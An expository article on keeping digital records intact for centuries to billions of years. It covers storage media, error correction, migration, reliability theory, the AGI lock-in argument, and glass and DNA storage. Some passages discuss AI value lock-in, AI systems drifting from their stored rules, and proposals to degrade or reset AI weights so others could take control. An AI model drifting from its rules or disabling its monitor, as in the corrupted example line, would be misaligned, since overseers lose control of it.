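# Preserving digital information intact across centuries and millennia

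## What must survive when a digital record is kept

Digital preservation is the work of keeping digital records usable for longer than the machines that made them. Libraries, archives, companies and governments do it, mostly planning a few decades ahead. Unlike a book or a painting, a digital file is a string of bits (ones and zeros), so each copy can match the original exactly, and copying can in principle continue forever. But storage devices wear out, manufacturers stop making the machines that read them, and organisations close. These problems matter most for records meant to last centuries, and the rules for artificial intelligence are a recent example. Safeguard code (software meant to keep a dangerous technology, such as a powerful AI system, within set limits) would have to stay intact for as long as the system ran, as would a value specification, a stored statement of the goals or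 principles the system is to follow.

For example, an institution might want to permanently keep a single page that lists what an AI system may and may not do. One line reads "The system must not switch off its monitor." The page is 3,000 characters long, and computers commonly store an English letter in eight bits, so it comes to 24,000 bits.

A digital record depends on four things. The first is its bits, which can change or vanish. The second is a means of reading them. A string of bits is a page of English only to software that treats 01110100 as the letter t, and if the file holds a program, someone also needs a processor, or an imitation of one, to run it. The third is the meaning, which can be lost even if every letter survives. "Monitor" has meant a school pupil with duties, a warship, a lizard and a computer screen, and a reader who knew only the last meaning would take a rule about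 school monitors for a rule about displays. The fourth is what archivists call a custodian, a person or organisation that thinks the record is worth keeping, pays for its storage and checks it for damage.

Ethan Miller, a storage researcher quoted in Popular Science's *Inside the search for the best way to save humanity’s data*, draws a coarser distinction, between content (the bits) and context (everything else a reader needs to understand them). It helps to split context into the means of opening a file and the meaning of what it contains, because one can be lost while the other survives. A file may open perfectly even though a word in it has changed meaning without the reader knowing.

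### How each medium holds a bit and loses it

A hard disk stores data on a spinning platter coated with a thin film of magnetic grains. Each bit occupies several grains, and the direction of their magnetisation encodes the data. Heat can, rarely, reverse a grain's magnetisation. Disk designers therefore follow a rule, given in *Multi-level recording in dual-layer FePt-C granular film for heat-assisted magnetic recording* (2023) as K_u·V / (k_B·T) > 60. Here K_u measures how strongly the material resists a change in the direction of its magnetisation, V is the volume of a grain, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. The ratio compares the energy needed to reverse a grain's magnetisation with the thermal energy.

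The ratio has to be this high because a grain's expected holding time grows exponentially with it. The usual estimate is about a nanosecond multiplied by e to the power of the ratio. A ratio of 60 gives about 3.6 billion years, while a ratio of 40, which a grain one third smaller would have, gives seven and a half years. The margin is wide because real films have grains of mixed sizes and neighbouring bits disturb one another. Manufacturers who want smaller bits use materials with a higher K_u, which are so hard to magnetise that the drive has to warm each spot with a laser as it writes. Seagate has shipped such drives in quantity since early 2025, according to Rosenthal (2026), in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026*.

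Hard disks seldom fail because their magnetism fades; motors, heads and electronics usually give out first. The best public record of disk failures comes from Backblaze, a cloud storage company that publishes failure data on its own drives. Backblaze (2026) put the failure rate for 2025 at 1.36% across 344,196 drives. In mid-2025, Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?* found that the failure rate peaked at 4.25% a year, in drives aged ten years and three months. The peak was 14.24% at seven years and nine months in the company's 2021 data, and 13.73% at a little over three years in its 2013 data.

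Drives do seem to be lasting longer, but the ten-year figure is less certain than it looks. Backblaze retires some drives while they still work, so these drop out of the data without counting as failures, and *HDD reliability* points out that only a small share of the drives in the data went into service more than ten years ago. The Government of Canada's *Electronic media collections care for small museums and archives* gives hard disks a more cautious lifespan of two to five years, and calls its figures rough estimates.

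Magnetic tape works on the same principle, with the magnetic particles glued to a plastic ribbon by a polymer binder. The binder is the weak part, because it decays chemically until the tape turns sticky, sheds its particles and will not play. The same Canadian guide puts the life of digital tape at five to ten years. HPE, which sells the cartridges, promises up to thirty if the owner stores them as recommended. Both could be right, since the first is a cautious estimate for small museums and the second a maker's claim for ideal conditions. A tape also needs a drive that can read it. IDM's *LTO-10 Breaks the Mold* (2025) reports that tenth-generation drives for LTO, the most widely used tape format, cannot read ninth-generation cartridges, whereas drives of every earlier generation could read cartridges from at least the generation before.

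Flash memory, used in phones, USB sticks and solid-state drives, stores bits as electric charge. Electrons held in an insulated layer inside each cell change the voltage at which the cell conducts (Ren, Du and colleagues, 2025, *Device-Level Optimization Techniques for Solid-State Drives*). A cell that stores one bit has two levels to tell apart, while one that stores four bits has sixteen, so a much smaller leak can push it into the wrong level. In tests on 160 chips that store three or four bits per cell, *STAR* (2025) attributed up to 48% of all bit errors to loss of charge over time.

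A solid-state drive can refresh its cells only while it has power. The industry's minimum standards for how long an unpowered drive must keep its data are short. Vasudevan (2012) gives one year at 30°C for consumer drives, and Dell's *PowerEdge* support note gives three months for the server drives it covers. These minimums apply to drives that have used up all their rated writes, and a lightly used drive should keep its data longer. Even so, the upper end of the Canadian guide's range of 10 to 100 years for flash looks optimistic.

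Specialists disagree about whether flash belongs in archives. At a storage meeting that the Library of Congress held in Washington in March 2026, Lauhoff and Shahidi, who work on tape at IBM, judged it unsuitable in *Data Storage Trends* (2026). They put the price of tape at about $2 a terabyte, against $15 for disk and roughly $70 for flash. Miller argued the opposite at the same meeting, proposing racks of flash that read and rewrite their data on a schedule. Rosenthal, who co-wrote an early version of that idea and admits the bias, thinks it deserves a detailed look. The racks would need electricity for as long as anyone wants the data.

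Recordable optical discs store data as spots that a laser has altered in a layer of dye. To read them, the player shines a weaker laser through the plastic and detects the light reflected by a metal layer. The dye can fade, and a silver layer can corrode. Gold does not corrode, which is why the Canadian Conservation Institute's *Longevity of Recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-rays* rates CDs with a gold layer and the most stable dye at more than 100 years. It rates ordinary recordable Blu-rays at five to ten. The hundred-year figure must be an extrapolation, since no recordable CD is nearly that old, and the ratings account for temperature and humidity but not pollutants. The gold CDs also hold only about 700 megabytes each.

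### Noticing damage and undoing it

If the last two bits of the t in "not" flip in the example page, the letter changes from 01110100 to 01110111, which is w, and the line now reads "The system must now switch off its monitor." The storage device reports no fault, and a spelling checker finds none. This is silent corruption (often called bit rot), a change in stored data that the system does not report.

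The oldest defence is a parity bit, an extra bit set to make the total number of ones even. The letter t contains four ones, so its parity bit is 0. If one bit flips, the count becomes odd and the check fails. The two flips that reverse this rule would make the count six, so the check would pass. A failed check also doesn't show which bit is wrong.

Three copies and a vote do better:

```
copy A   01110100   t
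copy B   01110111   w
copy C   01110100   t
vote     01110100   t
```

When three copies are compared, each position takes the value that at least two of them share. A custodian with only two copies could detect a disagreement but would not know which copy was correct.

A checksum is a short number computed from a file. The custodian stores it and later recomputes it to see whether the file has changed. A simple checksum might add up the standard codes of the letters, which gives 110 + 111 + 116 = 337 for "not" and 340 for "now". It would miss a change from "not" to "ton", which also adds up to 337. Archives use much stronger functions. With a 256-bit function such as SHA-256, random damage has about one chance in 10^77 of leaving the checksum unchanged.

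A checksum cannot restore a damaged file, because many different files can have the same checksum. It can identify which copy is intact, so an archive with checksums needs only one intact copy, while an archive that relies on a majority vote among copies needs two. The archive has to compute the checksum before the damage happens, since one computed afterwards will match the damaged file.

Error-correcting codes fall between parity and full copies. They add extra bits arranged so that the pattern of failed checks shows where the errors are. Flash drives depend on them. Ren and colleagues describe how the controller stores a few check bits with each block of data and uses them to correct errors on reading. If there are too many errors to correct, it adjusts the read voltage and tries again, and if that fails it reports an error. This report is valuable because without it the drive could return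 wrong data, and the custodian would have no reason to turn to another copy.

All of this works only if someone checks and repairs the copies often enough. Suppose each bit has one chance in a thousand of flipping in a year, a far worse error rate than that of real drives, and that copies fail independently, an assumption examined later. If p is the chance that a given bit is wrong in one copy, a three-way vote gets that bit wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. A single vote after a century leaves about 550 of the page's 24,000 bits wrong. Voting every year and rewriting the damaged copies each time leaves about seven wrong after the same century, and doing so monthly leaves fewer than one on average.

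The routine of reading every copy, checking it and repairing it from a good one is called scrubbing. All three cases use the same copies and voting rule, so the whole difference between them comes from how soon somebody repairs the damage.

### Moving to new machines

Scrubbing repairs data on the machines an archive already has. Eventually the custodian must replace those machines and copy everything to new ones, a process archivists call media migration.

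The Library of Congress described one such move in detail at its March 2026 meeting. Its preservation collection had grown from about ten gigabytes in 1990 to 33.4 petabytes (33.4 million gigabytes) in 1.25 billion files and other objects, according to Watts's *Library of Congress Storage Architecture*. The Library keeps three copies, two on tape and one in Amazon's cloud. Much of the tape was in Oracle SL8500 libraries, large cabinets in which robots fetch cartridges. The slides listed that model's end of life as July 2026.

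"End of life" here means that the maker's support ends. Nobody reported that the robots had stopped working or the tapes had faded. Oracle has left the tape-library business, and Spectra Logic's *When Legacy Tape Libraries Become Constraints* describes customers who received conflicting dates for the end of support, though Spectra Logic sells competing libraries and has reason to stress the point. The Library planned to buy outside support for the old equipment while it moved to a new system with 40 petabytes of tape and error-correcting codes spread across the media. Rosenthal (2025) writes in *The Bathtub Curve* that an archive wants to replace media because they are no longer economic, before they become unreliable, but at the Library the supplier's exit forced the timing.

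*Inside a 34-Petabyte Migration* describes one migration in detail. It does not name its institution, but the size and the machines match the Library's. A robot loads each cartridge, and the system copies its files to disk. Software then recomputes each file's checksum and compares it with the stored one. Files that match go on to the new system, which checks them again, and a person handles any mismatches. The plan was to move everything in 18 to 23 months, with staff working around the clock six days a week. That requires moving roughly 650 to 840 megabytes every second, with no allowance for breakdowns. The old and new systems would run side by side for at least two years.

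Keeping a digital record also takes continued funding. Watts and Barr (2025) estimated in *Library of Congress Storage Architecture* that the Library's yearly storage bill had risen from $1.07 million to $2.2 million in five years. By 2026 the Library was listing the effect of AI demand on equipment prices among its difficulties.

*Inside a 34-Petabyte Migration* gives seven to ten years as the usual interval between migrations. An archive that migrates this often, with two years of overlap each time, would spend between a fifth and a third of its existence migrating and go through 100 to 140 migrations in a thousand years. If each had a 99.9% chance of passing without loss, a generous guess, the chance that all of them did would be about 87 to 90%. Independent copies improve those odds a great deal, provided that someone is still there to start the next migration.

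People who have thought about long-term preservation disagree about what it depends on. Some hold that error-correcting codes and enough copies, checked and repaired often enough, can make the risk of loss as low as anyone likes, even over a billion years. Others prefer to write once to a medium that needs no upkeep, such as glass or DNA. Sceptics reply that nobody can run a test long enough to verify that any medium or code will preserve data for centuries. Many working archivists think that records last only as long as someone looks after them, whatever the technology.

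## The case that error correction and copies can preserve information for a billion years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that error-correcting codes and copies could keep information intact for millions or even trillions of years. The paper examines what would become possible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that people could use such systems to record a set of values in fine detail, preserve the record without loss, and build institutions that pursue those values for at least millions of years. Writers on the long-term future call this lock-in, meaning that some feature of the world, such as a set of ruling values, becomes stable for a very long time.

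They give three reasons for caring about the question. An institution that held badly chosen, inflexible values forever could be a permanent catastrophe. Liberal democracy, or humane values generally, may need some of the same stability to last. And if people could stabilise the world in many different ways, whoever acts early could have great influence over everything that follows. They make a claim about what people could build but say little about whether anyone will build it.

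The argument about information starts from how poorly earlier generations could record what they wanted. Spoken tradition changes with each telling. Writing is better, but the Bible doesn't contain enough for anyone to work out what its writers would have thought about a new technology. Finnveden and his co-authors expect future institutions to store far more, up to whole artificial minds that could answer questions about new cases, which would require preserving meaning as well as bits. The values could be almost anything, and their examples include a ban on certain weapons and reverence for a particular religion. In every case the record is a file, like the example page of rules for an AI system.

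They rely on error-correcting codes to fix small random errors, such as a flipped bit. An earthquake can destroy a whole data centre, including the extra bits used for error correction, so the institution also keeps copies in many places. Disasters of that size are hard to miss because a building falls down or a machine stops working, and the institution then has time to replace the lost copy before the next disaster. They conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could erase the record, by destroying every site at nearly the same time.

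They then argue that both threats would be small. For natural catastrophes, they cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance that one ends or permanently cripples humanity this century. They argue that machines should do better than people, because an asteroid or a supervolcano does most of its worldwide harm by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored fuel. For intelligent action, they rely on a much stronger assumption, that the institution already dominates the world militarily and economically. A museum or a safety institute that wanted to preserve one page of rules would not have that dominance to protect it.

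*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and his co-authors, calls the storage part of its case solid but expresses less confidence that AI systems would keep the same goals while learning about a changing world. The paper says error correction guarantees that data is stored and programs are executed correctly, but doesn't protect against changes that come from processing data correctly. An AI system could therefore hold a perfect copy of its original rules and still drift away from them.

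### A petabyte for a billion years

After publication, a reader asked how much longer a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would have to be to keep the chance of any error over a billion years below 1%. *AGI and Lock-in* links to Finnveden's reply, which is short enough to reproduce.

The calculation starts with an error rate of 3.7 × 10^-9 per byte per month, or about 1.5 × 10^-11 per bit per day. The system stores N copies of every bit and corrects them once a day by majority vote. A billion years is 365 billion days.

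With one copy there is nothing to compare. The chance that a bit never flips is e^(−1.5 × 10^-11 × 3.65 × 10^11), which is e^-5.5, or 0.4%. With three copies, the vote goes wrong only if two copies of the same bit flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is 3 × (1.5 × 10^-11)². With five copies, three have to flip on the same day. There are ten ways to pick the three, and the daily chance is 10 × (1.5 × 10^-11)³. A petabyte has 8 × 10^15 bits, which gives these totals:

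| Copies of each bit | Chance of losing a given bit in a billion years | Bits lost from a petabyte, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | nearly all |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10^-10 | about 2 million |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10^-20 | 0.0001 |

Five copies of each bit therefore give the whole petabyte about a 99.99% chance of surviving without an error. The example page has only 24,000 bits, so with three copies the chance of even one wrong bit over the same billion years would be roughly six in a million.

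Finnveden then considered the loss of whole sites. Suppose the institution keeps five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of destruction on any day, and replaces a lost site within a day. The chance of losing all five on one day is (0.001)^5, or 10^-15, which comes to about 0.04% over a billion years (365 billion days). Keeping five copies of each bit at each of the five sites takes 25 petabytes of storage for one petabyte of data.

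The result rests on a long list of assumptions:

- The error rate comes from an answer on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It describes RAM, a computer's working memory, and Finnveden expected that storage designed for stability would do better.
- The rate stays the same for a billion years, so somebody always replaces old hardware in time. Finnveden set aside the case of a drive that nobody touches, where the problem would be to make a device that does not age. Codes are no help once a whole disk has lost its magnetism.
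- Flips in different copies are independent failures, so that one makes another no more likely.
- The daily vote happens every day, and the machinery that carries it out adds no errors of its own. Finnveden thought those errors negligible in a careful design, though he allowed that N might have to be somewhat more than five.
- A site has a 0.1% chance of loss each day, or about one loss every three years. He considered this too pessimistic for a careful owner.
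- The sites fail independently of one another.
- Staff notice a lost site at once and fill its replacement within a day.
- A working civilisation supplies electricity, hardware and staff throughout.

He also left out attackers, and faulty software that writes the same mistake to every copy.

The informal error rate is the least serious of these concerns. If the true rate were a hundred times higher, five copies of each bit would leave about a hundred errors in the petabyte, but seven copies would reduce the chance of any error to about one in two million. There is also some room to vote less often, since voting once a year instead of once a day would leave about 13 wrong bits with five copies. One-day replacement would be difficult, because a petabyte a day is about 11.6 gigabytes per second, at least thirteen times the rate of the 34-petabyte tape migration described earlier. Independence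 matters most. If a single cause destroyed all the sites once in a hundred million years on average, the record would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a billion years, and extra copies of each bit would not improve those odds.

The reader who had asked the question wondered whether an institution that spent 96% of its storage on redundancy might lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden agreed that this would be a heavy burden if it applied to all data, but an institution would need that much redundancy only for a few crucial files.

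### Codes that need less than full copies

Plain repetition is a wasteful code, and the claim does not depend on it. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the least redundancy that reliable communication needs. He had in mind messages sent over a noisy line, but storage poses the same problem, with writing in place of sending and reading in place of receiving. If each bit has a chance p of flipping between writing and reading, each stored bit can carry at most this much information:

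```
C = 1 + p log2(p) + (1 − p) log2(1 − p)
```

Shannon proved that for any rate below the capacity, C, there are codes whose chance of error falls towards zero as the block of data gets longer. If 1% of bits flip, C is about 0.92, so a long file needs only about 9% more bits to be recovered perfectly with near certainty. Storing three copies and taking a majority vote on each bit adds 200% and still leaves about three bits in 10,000 wrong. Shannon's proof didn't give a practical way to build such codes, but *AGI and Lock-in* is right that the best modern ones come close to the limit.

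The theorem applies to one writing and one reading, and p grows with the time between them. At Finnveden's error rate, a disk that never aged would have about 5% of its bits wrong after 10 million years without scrubbing, and adding about 42% more bits would in theory be enough to recover everything. After 100 million years, a third of the bits would be wrong, and the record would have to be twelve times as long as the original. After a billion years, almost exactly half the bits would be wrong, as if set by coin tosses, and no code of reasonable size could recover anything. A code therefore works only if the disk is scrubbed often enough to keep p small.

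### Reliable computing from unreliable parts

Scrubbing takes a processor, and processors make mistakes too. The mathematician John von Neumann took up this problem in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952. One of his first examples was a memory. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) he considered a device that holds one bit by repeating its own signal, and that makes an error in each cycle with probability ε. If ρ_s is the chance that the device is still right after s cycles, then

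```
ρ_s − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)^s × (ρ_0 − 1/2)
```

Each cycle brings the chance of a correct output closer to 50%. Von Neumann called the end state irrelevance, because the output no longer depends on the input. With Finnveden's figures, the formula gives a single uncorrected bit a 50.001% chance of being right after a billion years.

Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three identical machines and take the majority of their outputs. The vote follows the same formula as the one between three copies of the example page, except that the voting component also fails with probability ε. If each input is wrong with probability η, the result is wrong with probability

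```
η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)
```

Over many rounds, this works only if ε is small enough. With ε at 1%, the error settles at about 1.03%. With ε at one sixth or more, the error climbs towards one half whatever its starting point, because the vote adds more errors than it removes. Triplication also triples the number of parts with each further step in a calculation, so a calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 of them.

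His better scheme replaced every wire with a bundle of N wires that all carry the same signal. A bundle counts as yes if at least 93% of its wires are on, and as no if at most 7% are on. Anything in between is a malfunction. After every operation, a set of components called the restoring stage pushes a mostly-on bundle closer to fully on and a mostly-off bundle closer to fully off, which keeps small errors from adding up. If components fail once in 200 operations, the chance of a malfunction in one operation is about 3% with 1,000 wires per bundle, 3 in 10 billion with 10,000, and 1 in 10^18 with 20,000.

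The logarithm arises because the chance of failure falls exponentially as the bundle grows. If a calculation takes w operations and its total chance of failure must not exceed η, each operation may fail with a probability of at most η/w. The bundle therefore has to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of w/η, and the whole calculation takes about w log w operations, compared with w for perfect parts. Von Neumann calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. A quarter more wires would make it 1,600 times as reliable. He thought bundles of this size were impractical with the technology of 1952. Modern chips fail far less often than once in 200 operations, so they would need much less redundancy if their errors are as rare and random as the theory requires.

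Von Neumann also thought it plausible, but did not prove, that a bundle of wires used as a memory should need no more than about 500 × ln(s/η) wires to hold a bit for s cycles with a chance of failure η. With one cycle a day and one chance in a million of failure, the formula gives about 9,900 wires for a year and about 20,200 for a billion years, so keeping the bit a billion times longer takes only about twice as many wires.

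Von Neumann and the Soviet mathematicians Dobrushin and Ortyukov showed that a circuit built from noisy gates (the elementary logic components) needs at most a logarithmic factor more gates than one built from perfect gates, and that some calculations need that many. In *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, Pippenger (1985) showed that a constant factor is enough for almost all functions. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) found what they believed was a mistake in the Soviet proof that parity, the question of whether a string has an odd number of ones, needs the logarithmic factor. They replaced that part of the proof and confirmed the result.

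The results are even better for storage alone. Taylor set out to build reliable memories from unreliable parts in *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968), and extended the work to calculation in a companion paper, *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968). According to Gács (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, Taylor's design holds K bits with a number of faulty parts that is only proportional to K, and a later design by Kuznetsov holds them for a time that grows exponentially with the memory's size.

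Gács also gave a limit on how long a memory of fixed size can hold information if its parts keep making random errors. It cannot hold even one bit for longer than a time that grows exponentially with its size. That time can be enormous, but eventually enough parts fail together to lose the bit.

These theorems have conditions that real machines may not meet. Gács assumed that a faulty component recovers by the next step, so his model excludes permanent failures. He noted that earlier designs need an intricate pattern of connections, which nobody could lay out in three dimensions without making some wires longer as the machine grows, and he assumed that longer wires fail more often. He instead designed a one-dimensional row of simple machines that repairs its own organisation as well as its data. Von Neumann conceded that a constant, independent error rate was unrealistic, since a component's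 failures may depend on its history, surroundings and inputs. He also warned that a bundle of wires can preserve its own errors. If each wire feeds back only into itself, the bundle is just N separate memories that decay independently, so the design has to shuffle the wires between cycles.

### How many copies forever would take

If any memory of fixed size eventually fails, a custodian who wants a record to last forever has to keep adding memory. Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, worked out a simple case in which the custodian starts with one hard drive, adds another each year at an independent location, and rebuilds every drive that fails. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing in any year, the data has about a 29% chance of surviving forever.

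One new copy a year is more than the mathematics requires. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, asked how slowly the number could grow. Let µ be the chance that one copy disappears in a year, and N(t) the number of copies in year t. If the copies fail independently, and the custodian replaces lost ones before the next year begins, the chance of losing all of them in year t is µ^N(t). The chance of surviving forever is the product

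```
P = (1 − µ^N(1)) × (1 − µ^N(2)) × (1 − µ^N(3)) × ...
```

With a fixed number of copies every factor is the same number below one, so the product shrinks to zero. A product of this kind stays above zero exactly when the sum of the yearly risks, µ^N(1) + µ^N(2) + µ^N(3) and so on, is finite. Now let the number of copies grow as a logarithm, N(t) = log_a(t), where a is the base. Then

```
µ^(log_a t) = t^(log_a µ)
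```

because both sides equal a raised to the power (log_a t) × (log_a µ). The yearly risk is therefore a power of t, and a sum of powers of t is finite when the exponent is below −1. That requires µ to be smaller than 1/a, or equivalently a to be smaller than 1/µ. The less reliable the copies, the smaller the base has to be and the faster their number has to grow.

For example, suppose each copy has a 1% chance of loss a year and the custodian keeps as many copies as the year number has digits. The base is 10, well below 1/µ, which is 100, so the condition holds.

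| Years | Copies | Total risk of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 1 | 9 × 1% = 9% |
| 10 to 99 | 2 | 90 × 0.01% = 0.9% |
| 100 to 999 | 3 | 900 × 0.0001% = 0.09% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 | 4 | 9,000 × 0.000001% = 0.009% |

The risks in the last column never add up to more than 10%, however far the table runs. Multiplying the chances of survival gives the information a 90.4% chance of lasting forever. Nine tenths of the risk falls in the first nine years, when there is only one copy. Always keeping one more copy than the rule requires would raise the chance of survival to 99.9%. In the year one billion the rule requires ten copies, and with each copy having a 1% chance of being lost per year, the custodian would have to replace one about every ten years.

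The same rule fails if each copy has a 10% chance of loss a year. Every row of the table would then have the same expected number of total losses, 0.9, and the sum would grow without limit. Keeping two copies for each digit would fix this, because two copies with a 10% risk are together as safe as one with a 1% risk.

Sandberg and Armstrong described making the copies' fates independent as very hard in practice, but showed that a limited amount of dependence does little harm. If half the copies always share one fate and the rest are independent, 18 copies are as safe as ten fully independent ones. They expected the greater danger to be common-mode failure, where one cause damages several or all copies, rather than the chance loss of every copy separately. Some of these causes would come from inside the system, such as a fault in the software that detects and replaces missing copies. To guard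 against them, Sandberg and Armstrong proposed running several independent copy-management systems and adding more over time. Other causes come from outside, and beyond some point further copies bring no benefit. Eubanks showed that if such an outside risk stays constant from year to year, the chance of surviving forever is again zero, however small the yearly risk.

They also found physical limits. Nothing travels faster than light, so the number of copies can grow no faster than the volume of an expanding sphere, though that is still much faster than the logarithmic growth required. In the very long run, the expansion of the universe cuts off the supply of material, and matter may become too unstable to store information.

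### What later writers have done with the claim

Most later discussion has accepted the claim about storage and focused on its consequences. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, applies the claim to keeping a constitution in force. A dominant power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and give the AGI the means to enforce it. The power would store copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that hold what a neural network has learned) in several places and occasionally reload the original to check whether newer versions had drifted.

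The essay also responds to the objection that nobody could set up a billion-year institution in one go. Leaders who were sure of ten years in power could use them to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Forethought calls this lock-in escape velocity. The same arithmetic applies here as to the growing number of copies. If each step had a 5% chance of failure, the 27 doublings from ten years to more than a billion would all succeed only about a quarter of the time, and the chance would keep falling with further doublings. For the plan to work indefinitely, the risk of failure has to fall with each step, fast enough for the total risk to stay finite.

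Formation Research, a group that works on the risks of lock-in, agrees that digital systems could preserve values without error, and regards this as a danger. To undo the reliability that the theorems provide, it suggests that designers could add random noise to an AI system's weights as it runs, build in regular restarts, or limit the system's lifespan. The group admits that noise would probably make a system worse at everything, including useful work.

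Restarting an AI system could also preserve its values, because the restart might bring back the original ones. *AGI and Lock-in* describes frequent resets to a trusted version as a way to prevent drift. Formation Research hopes that a restarted system would be poorly suited to a world that had changed, which would give others a chance to take control from it. Adding noise to the weights has a similar weakness, because an institution with clean copies could compare the weights with them and repair the damage. The group's ideas would work only on a system that could not change its own design, and it says they are meant for AI of roughly human ability.

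## The case that durable media can replace upkeep

Majority votes and spare copies protect a record only as long as somebody runs the votes and replaces the copies. Some engineers would rather write the record once, in a material so stable that the record would need no power, scrubbing or migration. It could then outlast the institution that made it.

The extreme case is a record of humanity meant to last between a million and a billion years. De Vries, Schellenberg and colleagues (2013) set out to make one possible in *Towards Gigayear Storage Using a Silicon-Nitride/Tungsten Based Medium*. A paper archive survives because its building keeps the air cool and dry. They thought it unlikely that any such building would keep working for a million years, so the medium has to survive without one. Microsoft's Project Silica, which stored data in glass, applied similar reasoning to commercial archives.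 Black (2026), who directed the research, wrote in *Project Silica* that one advantage of glass is that nobody has to copy or scrub the data. An archive's costs would then depend on how much data it writes and reads, not on how long it keeps it.

### Writing data in glass

Project Silica writes data with a laser whose pulses last femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second). A lens focuses each pulse on a point inside a glass plate, where the light is intense enough to change the glass permanently. The changed spot is a voxel, a three-dimensional pixel. Moving the focus up or down starts a new layer.

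The team developed two kinds of voxel. The first works only in fused silica, a very pure glass that few suppliers make. One laser pulse opens a tiny void, and a second stretches it in a direction set by the light's polarisation (the direction in which its electric field vibrates). The reading device can distinguish eight directions, enough for three bits per voxel. The team found that the first pulse's polarisation doesn't affect the result, so they split every pulse in two, using one half to finish a voxel and the other to start the next. The laser therefore completes one voxel per pulse, or ten million a second.

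The second kind works in borosilicate glass, which Microsoft Research's *Project Silica's advances in glass storage technology* compares to the glass in oven doors. A single laser pulse changes a spot's refractive index, which measures how much the glass slows light. Each pulse has one of four energies, so each spot stores two bits. With both kinds, the glass gives off light as a voxel forms, and the system uses that light to keep the laser's power steady.

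A microscope reads a plate by photographing one layer at a time. Polarised light reveals the stretched voids. For borosilicate, a phase-contrast microscope turns small differences in the speed of light through the glass into differences in brightness. Neighbouring voxels blur together, so the team trained a machine-learning model to identify the symbol each one holds.

Allison, Anderson and colleagues, in *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage*, published the results in *Nature* in February 2026. They used square plates 12 cm wide and 2 mm thick:

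| | Fused silica | Borosilicate |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of data | 301 | 258 |
| Usable capacity | 4.84 terabytes | 2.02 terabytes |
| Writing speed with one beam | 25.6 megabits per second | 18.4 megabits per second |

The team wrote data to borosilicate glass at 65.9 megabits per second using four beams. Nature Asia's *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (2026) gives that speed in the same sentence as the 4.84 terabytes, but the 4.84 terabytes is for fused silica, and the paper's ageing test used borosilicate. Filling a fused-silica plate takes about 17 days with one beam, and filling a borosilicate plate takes almost three days with four. The 24,000-bit example page of rules for an AI system would take about a thousandth of a second to write.

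### What an ageing test measures

Nobody can wait 10,000 years to see whether a plate survives, so engineers heat it and measure how fast it decays. De Vries and colleagues explain the method with the Arrhenius law, the rule behind the earlier estimate for magnetic grains:

```
τ = (1/f) × e^(ΔE / (k_B·T))
```

τ is the average time before a bit changes, ΔE is the energy needed to change it, and k_B and T are as before, with T in kelvin. The attempt frequency, f, is how often the vibrating atoms get a chance to cross the energy barrier, assumed to be a billion times a second.

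Suppose error correction can handle one wrong bit in 100,000. Over a time t much shorter than τ, the share of changed bits is about t/τ, so τ must be at least 100,000 times t. This requires a barrier of 63 k_B·T for a million years and 70 k_B·T for a billion years. The barrier needs to be only a ninth higher for data to last a thousand times longer, because it grows with the logarithm of the storage time.

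Raising T shrinks the ratio ΔE/(k_B·T) and makes the same change happen sooner. If the same share of errors, α, is acceptable in the test and in storage, the test temperature has to be at least

```
T_test = T × ln(t × f/α) / ln(t_test × f/α)
```

A medium meant to hold data for a million years at 27°C (300 K), with no more than one error in a million bits, can be tested in an hour at 188°C (461 K) or in a year at 107°C.

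De Vries and colleagues heated tungsten lines a tenth of a micrometre wide, sealed in silicon nitride, a hard ceramic. The lines showed no visible damage after an hour at 200°C, and another test at 575°C did not harm them either. But in a sample made of the same materials and covered in tiny QR codes, the heat cracked the top layer of nitride. The tungsten under the cracks was still in place, but software could no longer read many of the codes. The Arrhenius calculation covers atoms crossing an energy barrier, not cracks in a coating. Four hours at 1,100°C, which a hot spot in a house fire can reach, destroyed the lines completely.

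Project Silica's test has the same limit. The team heated borosilicate plates to 440–500°C and used light scattering to track how the voxels faded. Extrapolating from those results, they estimated a life of more than 10,000 years at 290°C, and longer at room temperature. In *Microsoft's Project Silica* (2026), Rosenthal calls this a very large extrapolation, though a normal one for such tests, and accepts that undisturbed plates would be effectively immortal. The team's estimate leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion, so it does not cover a plate that someone drops or one that lies in wet soil for a thousand years.

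### Storing data in DNA

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T. If A stands for 00, C for 01, G for 10 and T for 11, the letter t (01110100) becomes CTCA and the example page becomes 12,000 DNA letters. Chemists make short strands much more reliably than long ones, so software cuts the text into pieces. If each strand carried 100 DNA letters of text, the page would need 120 strands. The strands are mixed together in no fixed order, so each also carries an address that gives its place in the file. The software also adds error-correcting codes, because some letters come out wrong and some strands go missing.

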